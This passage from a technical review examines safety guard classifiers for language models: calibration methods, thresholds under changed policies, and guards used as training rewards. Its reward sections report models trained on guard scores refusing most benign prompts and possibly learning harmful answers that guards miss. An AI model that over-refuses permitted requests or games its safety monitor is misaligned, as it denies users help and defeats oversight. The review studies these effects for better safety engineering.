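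Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each verdict. The operator then divides each verdict's probability on a real item by its probability on the blank input. Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 0.989 probability of being safe, which leaves 0.011 for unsafe. If it gives a real prompt a 0.10 probability of being unsafe, the method produces 0.10/0.011 = 9.1 for "unsafe" and 0.90/0.989 = 0.91 for "safe". Rescaling these two values to sum to one gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.91, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

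The method treats a preference for one label on blank input as bias. That assumption is questionable for a guard model, because a blank message is safe.

The table gives average ECE in per cent for six of the nine guards. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the benchmarks.

| Guard | Prompts, original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses, original | Temperature | Contextual |
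|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Guard (Defensive) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Contextual calibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for most guards, but by less than 3 points. It raised WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation set from 33.8% to 58.7%. WildGuard was already too strict for those labels, and the correction pushed its verdicts further towards "unsafe". Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, by up to 3.3 points. Neither method brought any guard's average ECE below 10%.

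### Results since 2024

LLaDA-Guard, the guard that scores how well it can restore hidden words under each label, had an average ECE of 0.0875 on seven benchmarks absent from its training. In their abstract, Lek and colleagues compare this with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard-8B, but the next-lowest average, from Llama Guard 3, was 0.0951, only 0.0076 higher. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, but it had no very bad results on the others.

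Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.27 on OpenAI's lenient moderation set, probably partly because it ran in strict mode. It is unclear how much LLaDA-Guard's training objective contributes to its calibration. Lek and colleagues used the same weights to run an ordinary guard that predicts only the verdict, but they compared the two versions on AUPRC and F1, not ECE.

ECE figures can be compared reliably only within one study. On OpenAI's moderation set, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 33.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues report 7.1% and 20.6%, respectively. Prompts or calculations must have differed between the studies, so the difference between WildGuard's 14.4% in 2024 and LLaDA-Guard's 8.75% doesn't measure progress.

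ECE can also hide rare but extreme mistakes. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower average ECE than Qwen3Guard-8B (12.7% versus 13.8%), but its average cross-entropy was much higher (1.69 versus 0.48). Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors most heavily, so Llama Guard 4 was probably sometimes wrong while almost certain. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average cross-entropy, 0.33.

A guard's score can change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a probability of 0.41. Such swings make any threshold unreliable, because a user who rephrases a question may get an answer whose score falls on the other side of the threshold.

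Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase responses, then trained six guards to give every version of a response the same score. The target score for each set was usually on the cautious side of the middle. They did not train for calibration, but it improved in four of the six guards. ECE on BeaverTails fell by 35% for the smaller Llama Guard 3 and 28% for the larger one, and by 8% to 12% for the two ShieldGemma models. It rose for both Granite Guardian models, which were initially well calibrated, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller and from 0.087 to 0.127 for the larger.

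Combining paraphrase training with temperature scaling worked better for Llama Guard than either method alone. The larger model's ECE fell from 0.256 to 0.174 with temperature scaling, to 0.182 with paraphrase training, and to 0.118 with both. The temperature chosen for the original model was 5.0, the highest value in the search, so a higher limit might have improved the result of temperature scaling.

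Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The same small language model filtered them. When Pinneri and Louizos checked it against human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for equivalence. Keeping only the pairs it accepted most confidently raised this to 83% or more but discarded most of the genuine paraphrases. A guard trained on pairs that differ in meaning could learn to overlook small changes in wording that matter under a detailed policy, such as whether a reply states an amount.

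### How common violations are

Even with a fixed policy and an unchanged guard, precision depends on how much of the traffic violates the policy. Take a guard that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted content, and give it 10,000 messages:

| Share of traffic in violation | Violations caught | Permitted messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 900/1,350 = 67% |
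| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 90/585 = 15% |

When 1% of messages violate the policy, more than five out of six flags are false alarms. To return to 67% precision with the same recall, the guard would have to cut the share of permitted messages it flags to about 0.45%, one eleventh of its current rate.

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic. In the versions that Liu and colleagues used, 65% of Aegis prompts and 55% of BeaverTails responses were unsafe, compared with 13% of ToxicChat, which comes from users of a public chatbot. An operator who takes a guard's precision from a benchmark will therefore usually expect too few false alarms.

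If the operator knows the share of violations in both places, a formula can correct the probabilities. Let π be the share in the data on which the guard was calibrated and π′ the share in the new traffic. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is a violation equal the odds for an average item, π/(1 − π), multiplied by a factor that measures how much more typical the item is of violations than of permitted content. Only the first part changes with the traffic, so the corrected probability p′ satisfies

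p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a guard calibrated on data that is half unsafe gives a message a 0.90 probability of being unsafe, or odds of 9 to 1. If 10% of the new traffic violates the policy, the odds become 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the probability is 0.50. If 1% violates it, the probability is 0.08.

The formula assumes that the original probabilities are calibrated and that violations and permitted messages each look the same as before, with only their proportions changed. This is reasonable when a homework helper with an unchanged policy opens to a second school. It is doubtful when users start trying new jailbreaks, because the violations then look different. The operator must also know π′. Lek and colleagues assume equal shares of violations and permitted messages for their probabilities, and note that the real proportion is often unknown.

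A policy change breaks the assumption. When the dosing answers move from the barred group to the permitted group, the contents of both groups change, so the factor for a dosing answer is wrong no matter how accurately the operator estimates π′.

### Why recalibration can't change the order

All these adjustments keep items in the same order. Write z for the logit difference u − s. Temperature scaling divides z by a positive number, while prior correction adds a constant to it. Contextual calibration also adds a constant, because dividing each verdict's probability by a fixed value multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The adjusted probability is therefore always

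p′ = σ(az + b), with a > 0

which rises whenever z rises. If item A scores above item B before the adjustment, it does so afterwards. A threshold can flag both items, neither, or A alone. If the new policy permits A and bars B, no combination of threshold and recalibration gives the right verdict on both.

Suppose the pharmacy reuses the homework helper's guard, which learned to flag replies that state a dose. Reply A states that a healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. Reply B advises the customer to take a few extra tablets if the pain is bad. The pharmacy permits A and prohibits B, but the guard gives A a 0.90 probability of being unsafe and gives B, which states no dose, only 0.60.

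| Threshold | Reply A (states the limit) | Reply B (a few extra tablets) | Result for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Passes | Passes | Harmful advice reaches the customer |
| 0.75 | Flagged | Passes | Both verdicts wrong |
| 0.50 | Flagged | Flagged | Customer doesn't get a permitted answer |

A temperature of 3 changes the probabilities to 0.68 and 0.53, and the operator has the same three choices.

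Recalibration can even hide the problem. In the earlier example, the homework helper's guard had a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85 on 1,000 replies under the pharmacy's policy. A temperature of about 1.7 lowers its confidence to 0.85 and its ECE to zero, but the guard still flags all 100 permitted dosing answers. The same happens with real guards. When Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to the smaller ShieldGemma, its ECE on BeaverTails fell from 0.48 to 0.32 while its accuracy stayed at 47.75%. They show that temperature scaling never changes a verdict when the threshold is 0.5.

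If a guard scores each category of harm separately, the pharmacy could raise the threshold for medical advice without changing those for weapons and self-harm. Within medical advice, though, A still scores above B. A policy-conditioned guard takes the policy text as input, so a new policy can change z itself and reverse the order, provided the guard follows the text.

### Qwen3Guard's strictness setting

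The order limits Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label in much the same way, as the label's construction helps to explain. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers noticed that a guard trained on a higher proportion of safe examples became more permissive about borderline cases. They split their training data in half and trained two guards on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data. Items on which the strict and lenient guards disagreed became "Controversial". (The report is inconsistent about which proportion produced the strict guard.)

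The label therefore marks content whose verdict depends on how strict the guard is. Counting this content as unsafe works roughly like lowering the threshold, and counting it as safe works roughly like raising it. The table compares the F1 scores (%) of the 4-billion-parameter model and a version trained on only two labels.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
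| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

The right mode adds about 10 points on the two lenient prompt sets and about 5 on Aegis. The wrong mode lowers scores by 11 points on Aegis and 5 on ToxicChat. On Aegis 2.0, neither mode beats the two-label version. The comparison doesn't test keeping two labels and choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark, which might produce much of the same gain.

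Operators can use the setting easily and without access to probabilities, but it applies to every topic at once. A pharmacy that chooses the loose mode to permit dosing answers also permits whatever the guard labels controversial about violence, sex or politics.

### Probabilities from reasoning guards

Calibration methods need a probability, and a reasoning guard doesn't readily provide one. Its reasoning has usually stated the conclusion by the time it writes "unsafe", so the probability of that word is likely to be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. To estimate a probability for the content, the operator can run the guard several times and count the verdicts. If 14 of 20 runs end in "unsafe", the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. This takes 20 times the computation of a single run, and reasoning already adds computation to each run.

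Twenty runs also give a coarse score, with only 21 possible values. Suppose an operator can flag at most 0.45% of permitted messages, as in the example above, but 2% of permitted messages get an "unsafe" verdict in all 20 runs. Even a threshold of 20 out of 20 would flag too many, so the operator could stay within the limit only by flagging nothing. The runs can also agree on a wrong verdict, since a guard that misreads a rule may misread it every time.

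If a guard is trained to give verdicts both with and without reasoning, like the one Sreedhar and colleagues built, an operator can use less compute by taking the probability from its verdict-only mode. That probability describes the verdict-only mode's decisions, which can differ from those the guard makes after reasoning, especially on unusual policies. The operator could use it to select uncertain items for the reasoning mode, then measure the error rates of the whole system. The calibration figures from Liu and colleagues and from Lek and colleagues are weak evidence about reasoning guards, because both teams tested only guards that give a verdict without reasoning first.

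### The labels a deployer needs

To set a threshold for a new policy, an operator needs examples from its own traffic, labelled under that policy. It should first use them to check whether the guard usually scores barred items higher than permitted ones. A pharmacy, for example, would compare the scores of harmful advice it bars with those of dosing answers it permits. If the barred items don't usually score higher, no threshold will separate the two groups well, and the operator should rewrite the policy text, retrain the guard or choose another one.

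If a model's scores rank examples well enough, a modest number of labels can improve its calibration, because temperature scaling fits only one parameter. Liu and colleagues compared temperatures fitted on XSTest with temperatures fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in per cent, on WildGuard's test prompts.

| Guard | No scaling | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on 100 WildGuard examples |
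|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |

Choosing a threshold takes more labelled data, because the operator has to estimate two error rates. With 100 labelled violations and a true recall of 90%, the recall estimate will usually fall within 6 percentage points of the truth. With 1,000 labelled permitted messages and a true false-alarm rate of 5%, the false-alarm estimate will usually fall within 1.4 points. That error still matters because, if 1% of traffic is in violation and recall is 90%, precision is 20% at a false-alarm rate of 3.6% but 12% at 6.4%.

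Rare violations also take more labelling to find. If 1% of messages are violations, an operator would have to label about 10,000 random messages to find 100. It can save work by labelling every message that scores above some low cut-off and a random one in 50 of the rest, then counting each message in the random sample 50 times. Only the random sample can reveal violations that the guard scores as safe, and it also lets the operator estimate π′ for the prior correction. But each missed violation in that sample stands for about 50, so the recall estimate will be rough unless the sample is large.

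The operator should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure error rates on another, because a threshold will look better on the data used to choose it than on new traffic. Someone also has to settle debatable cases before labelling starts, such as whether a dose in grams counts as medical advice. Otherwise the threshold will reflect the annotators' disagreement as much as the guard's errors.

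## Using a guard as a reward and a reward model as a filter

A guard and a reward model both score responses, so developers can use each in the other's role. They can train a language model to write responses that a guard rates safe, but the guard then has to score text from a model that is learning to get good scores from it. They can also block any response that a reward model scores too low, but the reward model then has to score that response without another to compare it with.

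### What training does to a guard's errors

A guard used as a filter misjudges some of the responses the language model writes. When the guard instead supplies the reward, training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including harmful ones that the guard wrongly rates safe.

Suppose a language model responds to a dangerous request 100 times. It refuses 50 times and gives a harmful answer 50 times, and the guard catches 45 of the harmful answers. Used as a filter, the guard lets 5 through. If the developer instead trains the model with the guard's verdict as the reward, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, training eliminates the 45 answers that were scored 0 and leaves the other responses in the same proportions. Harmful answers now make up 5 in 55 responses, or 9%, down from 50% before training. But the same guard is now useless as a filter for this model, because it misses every harmful answer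 that remains.

A policy change can make this worse. The pharmacy's borrowed guard, for example, gave a higher safety score to the reply that recommended a few extra tablets than to the one that stated the 4-gram limit. A language model trained on those scores would learn to recommend the extra tablets.

The language model can also get the maximum reward by refusing every request, because guards rate nearly all refusals safe. A reward based only on the guard's verdict doesn't measure whether the reply helped.

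### Qwen3Guard as a reward

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team tested a guard as a reward for Qwen3-4B, both alone and combined with a helpfulness score. The guard-only reward was 1 if the 4-billion-parameter guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, including when the label was "controversial". The hybrid reward added WorldPM, a reward model for helpfulness. An acceptable answer received its WorldPM score, a refusal received at most −5, and an unsafe answer received at most −10.

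The training prompts were harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The team used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model as judges, to avoid grading the language model with the guard used to train it. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality.

| Mode | Reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate |
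|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Direct answer | Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Direct answer | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Reasoning first | None | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Reasoning first | Guard only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Reasoning first | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

A high refusal rate is partly appropriate because 90.5% of the test prompts are harmful. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model trained on the guard alone must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

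The hybrid reward avoided this, but the two judges gave different estimates of how safe the resulting model was. Before training, in direct-answer mode, the larger Qwen model rated 52.5% of answers unsafe and WildGuard rated 35.3% unsafe, a ratio of about 1.5. After hybrid training, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of about seven. The language model may have learned to write harmful answers that guards tend to miss. Alternatively, training may have removed the obvious cases and left borderline ones, on which any two judges would disagree more often.

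The hybrid reward also penalizes refusals, which is itself a policy choice. Under the homework helper's policy, refusing to give a paracetamol dose is correct. Qwen3Guard has no category for medical advice, so it would probably label an answer that gives the dose as safe. That answer would then get its full helpfulness score and the refusal at most −5, so training would teach the language model to break the policy.

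### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, consider a system in which a guard will also filter the language model's outputs after training. They argue that rewarding the language model for passing the filter pushes its outputs to just inside the guard's threshold, where the guard is least reliable. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs for being far from the threshold on either side:

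R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

Here u is the score from a Skywork reward model and t is the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 2. The second term is 0.45 for an output with t = 0.05 or t = 0.95, but only 0.05 for one with t = 0.55.

Clearly harmful outputs earn a reward because the filter should block them. Ball and Haupt justify this with a theorem. They assume that the value of showing an output never rises as t increases, that the value of blocking it never falls, and that the two are equal at the threshold. If the system always takes the better action, the value it achieves is then lowest at the threshold.

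For example, suppose t is calibrated, showing the user a safe answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one is worth −1, and blocking an answer is worth 0. Showing an output is worth 1 − 2t on average, so the system's value falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 0.5, then stays at 0 because the system blocks the output. Here a clearly harmful draft is no better than a borderline one, so the theorem supports moving outputs towards the safe end more than towards the unsafe end. The theorem also requires a score that rises with the chance of harm, which a guard's score may not do under a new policy.

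Ball and Haupt trained four language models on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. They compared the combined reward with the reward model alone and with the guard alone (only the |t − 0.5| term). They then filtered the outputs with Llama Guard 2 and had GPT-4.1 rate what the user would see, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked output scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness. The table gives helpfulness, then harmfulness.

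| Language model | Before training | Reward model only | Guard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.26 / 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.66 / 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 |

For the three larger models, the guard alone matched or beat the reward model alone. The guard was clearly better only on Gemma's harmfulness, and the two rewards did equally well on the larger Qwen models. These similar results make sense because Skywork's reward models also learn safety preferences and did well on RewardBench 2's safety subset.

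When the guard was its only source of reward, the smallest model began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Ball and Haupt attribute this to the model's limited capacity. The model still earned a high reward, because a refusal that the guard rates clearly safe earns nearly the maximum of 0.5. Answers to ordinary requests already earned almost as much before training, so the pressure to refuse must have come from the other prompts. The small model probably could not limit its refusals to those prompts.

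A weaker guard caused a similar drop in helpfulness in a larger model. When Ball and Haupt trained Qwen2.5-7B with the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma as the only reward, its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

The good results for guard-only training are also fragile. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, harmfulness still fell, but helpfulness also fell for every model except the largest. When Ball and Haupt replaced GRPO with proximal policy optimization on the 7B model, harmfulness fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. Each result comes from a single training run, with outputs of at most 96 tokens.

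The results also don't establish that avoiding the boundary is what helps. Ball and Haupt don't report a run that rewards simply passing the filter, which is the practice they criticize. Before training, 80% to 93% of the answers to jailbreaks, depending on the model, already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so few were near the boundary. An overconfident guard makes many of its mistakes at these extremes, where the reward doesn't discourage them.

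One variant shows the danger of relying on the filter. For prompts that a classifier judged unsafe, Ball and Haupt rewarded answers for being clearly unsafe, so that the filter could catch them easily. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers, up from 33, but enough harmful ones still passed to raise the model's harmfulness from 0.14 to 0.27. One answer that passed gave tips for cheating in a maths exam.

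Ball and Haupt leave open what happens if the deployed filter differs from the guard used in training, as it would after a policy change. A new filter can block more than the old one, but it can't make the language model give answers it was trained to withhold. For example, if the children's homework helper became the pharmacy's assistant, replacing the filter would not bring back the dosing answers.

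### Training towards a held-out policy

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) tests different models as rewards for policies absent from the training data of its own model, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM). CSRM reads a policy, a conversation and a response. Its reward is the log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe", so it can also serve as a guard.

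CSRM learns from safety labels and ranked pairs. Many pairs contain the same response under a strict and a lenient wording of one rule, and CSRM learns to score it as safer under the lenient wording. This resembles the paired loss in *PolicyShiftGuard*. A language model also generated new categories for existing conversations, and some of these categories made a safe response unsafe.

Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on five policies from CoSApien, using each reward multiplied by a helpfulness score. The table shows their results for REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method without a critic, averaged over the five policies. Higher is better in every column.

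| Source of the safety reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no guard training | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

Llama Guard 3, the fixed-taxonomy guard, produced the least safe language models. Its lowest safety score, 0.62, was for an Arab book publisher whose policy bans any mention of alcoholic drinks or pork, which ordinary harm taxonomies do not cover. (Its figures for two other policies are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, so its averages are approximate.)

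CSRM had the best combined score under all five policies, but the general model produced safer language models under each one. An operator who cares much more about violations than about unhelpful replies might prefer the general model.

CSRM also follows its policy only partly. When the policy included the relevant rule, CSRM flagged 84.3% of a set of BeaverTails responses that violated it. Deleting the rule lowered this by 12.5 points, while replacing it with a rule that permitted the content lowered it by 70.8 points. Some of the responses may have also broken another rule, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who relaxes a policy should state what is now permitted instead of only deleting the ban.

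### Reward models as filters

To block content with a reward model, an operator needs a score that means the same thing for every prompt, a threshold on that score, and a way to judge a prompt before there is a response. Training on ranked pairs alone provides none of these, partly because the rankings stay the same if all the scores for a prompt rise or fall by the same amount. The score should also measure only safety, or the filter will block harmless answers that are badly written.

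Meta used a reward model as a filter during training. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, the safety score determined the reward for prompts tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score determined the reward in all other cases. At that threshold, the safety model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. For every 100 unsafe responses, it flagged 55, along with about 7 safe ones.

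Low recall matters less in training, because training uses the safety score for every prompt tagged as risky, whatever the response scores. A deployed filter using the same threshold would miss nearly half of the violations. In a separate comparison in *Llama 2*, adding a loss term for safety raised the share of unsafe responses caught at a fixed cut-off from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model filtered poorly on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's test data, even though its training includes a boundary at zero, which should make it a better filter. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its F1 works out to 72%, barely above the 70% that a filter would get by blocking everything. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier missed 8 of the unsafe responses and flagged 22 of the safe ones.

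These figures, like the earlier XSTest result, conflict with the accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured for the cost model. If the cost model still ranks the responses well, a higher cut-off would fix much of the problem. An operator would need labelled examples to find that cut-off, even though the model is supposed to have a built-in one.

A model that scores responses can't score a prompt alone, so Jiang and colleagues made up a response, "Sure" followed by the prompt itself, and scored it under a policy that treats compliance with a harmful request as unsafe. CSRM had F1 scores of 94.1% on XSTest and 83.1% on OR-Bench, both tests of needless refusal. Llama Guard 3 had 83.6% and 78.4% in the same format, but it can classify prompts directly and might have done better that way. CSRM was also trained on safety labels, so its results don't show that an ordinary reward model could do the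 same.

A system needs no threshold if the language model writes several drafts and the reward model picks the best. Meta selected training examples for Llama 2 this way. In a deployed product, though, the user would still receive a forbidden answer if every draft broke the policy.

### Why benchmark scores don't settle which is better

No published experiment appears to have trained a guard and a reward model from the same base model on the same data and then tested both on a held-out policy. Comparing a guard's F1 with a reward model's pairwise accuracy is no substitute, because the two metrics measure different abilities.

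Suppose that 40 of 100 response pairs contain one safe and one unsafe response, and that in the other 60 both are safe but annotators preferred one for its tone. A guard that gives every response the right verdict has an F1 of 100%, but if it has to guess on the other 60 pairs, its expected pairwise accuracy is 70%. A reward model could rank all 100 pairs correctly and still have no single threshold that separates safe from unsafe responses, because its scores also vary between prompts.

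Pairwise accuracy also depends on how different the paired responses are. Meta's safety reward model ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly overall. It ranked 94.3% correctly when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 55.3% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. On the same test set, its precision and recall at the 0.15 threshold give an F1 of 68%. This is close to the overall pairwise accuracy only by coincidence, since a different threshold would change the F1 but not the pairwise accuracy.

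Scores for guards and reward models aren't comparable even when the prompts come from the same source. Do-Not-Answer, for example, is used to test both. *RewardBench* (2024) reports that a reward model built from Mistral-7B chose the better response in 61.8% of the Do-Not-Answer pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The guard GSPR had an F1 of 47.1% on the version used to test it, where flagging every item would give about 17%. The reward model's higher score doesn't show which model would catch more violations.

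The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues removed parts of CSRM's training data. All figures are percentages.

| CSRM training data | F1 on CoSApien | F1 on DynaBench | Pairwise accuracy on Safe RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without strict-lenient pairs or invented categories | 82.4 | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| With strict-lenient pairs | 81.5 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
| With strict-lenient pairs and invented categories | 94.6 | 75.8 | 76.3 |

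Adding the strict-lenient pairs raised pairwise accuracy by 10.5 points but did not improve F1 on CoSApien's held-out policies. Adding the invented categories raised that F1 by 13.1 points but left pairwise accuracy almost unchanged, so in both cases a gain on one measure did not predict a gain on the other.

The experiment also suggests that varied policies in the training data help more on held-out policies than training on rankings does. The evidence is limited, because CoSApien has only 200 items here and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model CSRM started from, already had an F1 of 73.4% on DynaBench. No version of CSRM was trained on rankings alone, so the experiment doesn't compare a guard with an ordinary reward model.

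To compare guards and reward models directly, researchers could label one set of responses safe or unsafe under several policies. They would then train a guard on the labels and a reward model on pairs formed from them, starting from the same base model and including the policy in both inputs. Both models' scores can rank pairs, so pairwise accuracy on held-out policies would be a fair common measure. To compare F1, the researchers would have to fit both models' thresholds on the same small set of labels from the held-out policy. Otherwise the reward model might apply the policy correctly and still get a low F1 because it has no natural cut-off.
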